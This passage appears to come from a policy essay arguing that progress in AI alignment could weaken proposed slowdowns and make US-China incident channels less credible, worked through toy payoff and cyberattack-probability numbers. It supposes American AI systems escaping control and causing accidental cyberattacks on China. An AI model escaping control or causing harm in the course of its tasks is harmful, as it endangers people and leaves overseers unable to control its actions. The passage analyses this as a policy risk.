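Success in alignment might mainly have prevented restraint that was still only proposed. Amodei's proposed law would delay the automation of most white-collar work by several months, and the international slowdown that Lifland wants would last for years. Both would be harder to justify if AI seemed to be under control. Amodei was also concerned that AI was improving itself too quickly, which might have been enough to sustain his proposal, though probably in a weaker form.

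In the example of two equal states, the advance helps on average unless fear would otherwise have produced a mutual pause with a probability above two-thirds. Nothing in the record of 2026 supports a probability that high. If the probability of a pause was 20 percent, the advance would raise each state's expected payoff by about 0.25. If the advance only appeared to work and the risk was still 15 percent, the states would lose about 0.1 on average, because they would have given up any chance of a pause.

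The two governments would probably have continued their dialogue, since it serves trade and diplomacy as well as safety. But alignment success could have made the incident channel less effective, because the less often AI systems escape control, the more a government's report of an accident sounds like an excuse.

Suppose that China suffers ten serious cyberattacks by American AI systems each year, nine accidental and one deliberate, so that any given attack has a 10 percent chance of being deliberate. If better alignment cuts the number of accidents by 90 percent, China suffers only 1.9 attacks a year, but each has a 53 percent chance of being deliberate. If China retaliates whenever it thinks an attack was more likely deliberate than not, it never retaliates before the improvement in alignment and always does afterwards. It would then treat almost one accident a year as an act of war, and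 a phone call from Washington would not be enough to stop it. Washington would have to provide evidence, such as records of the instructions the system had received, which it might be reluctant to hand over.
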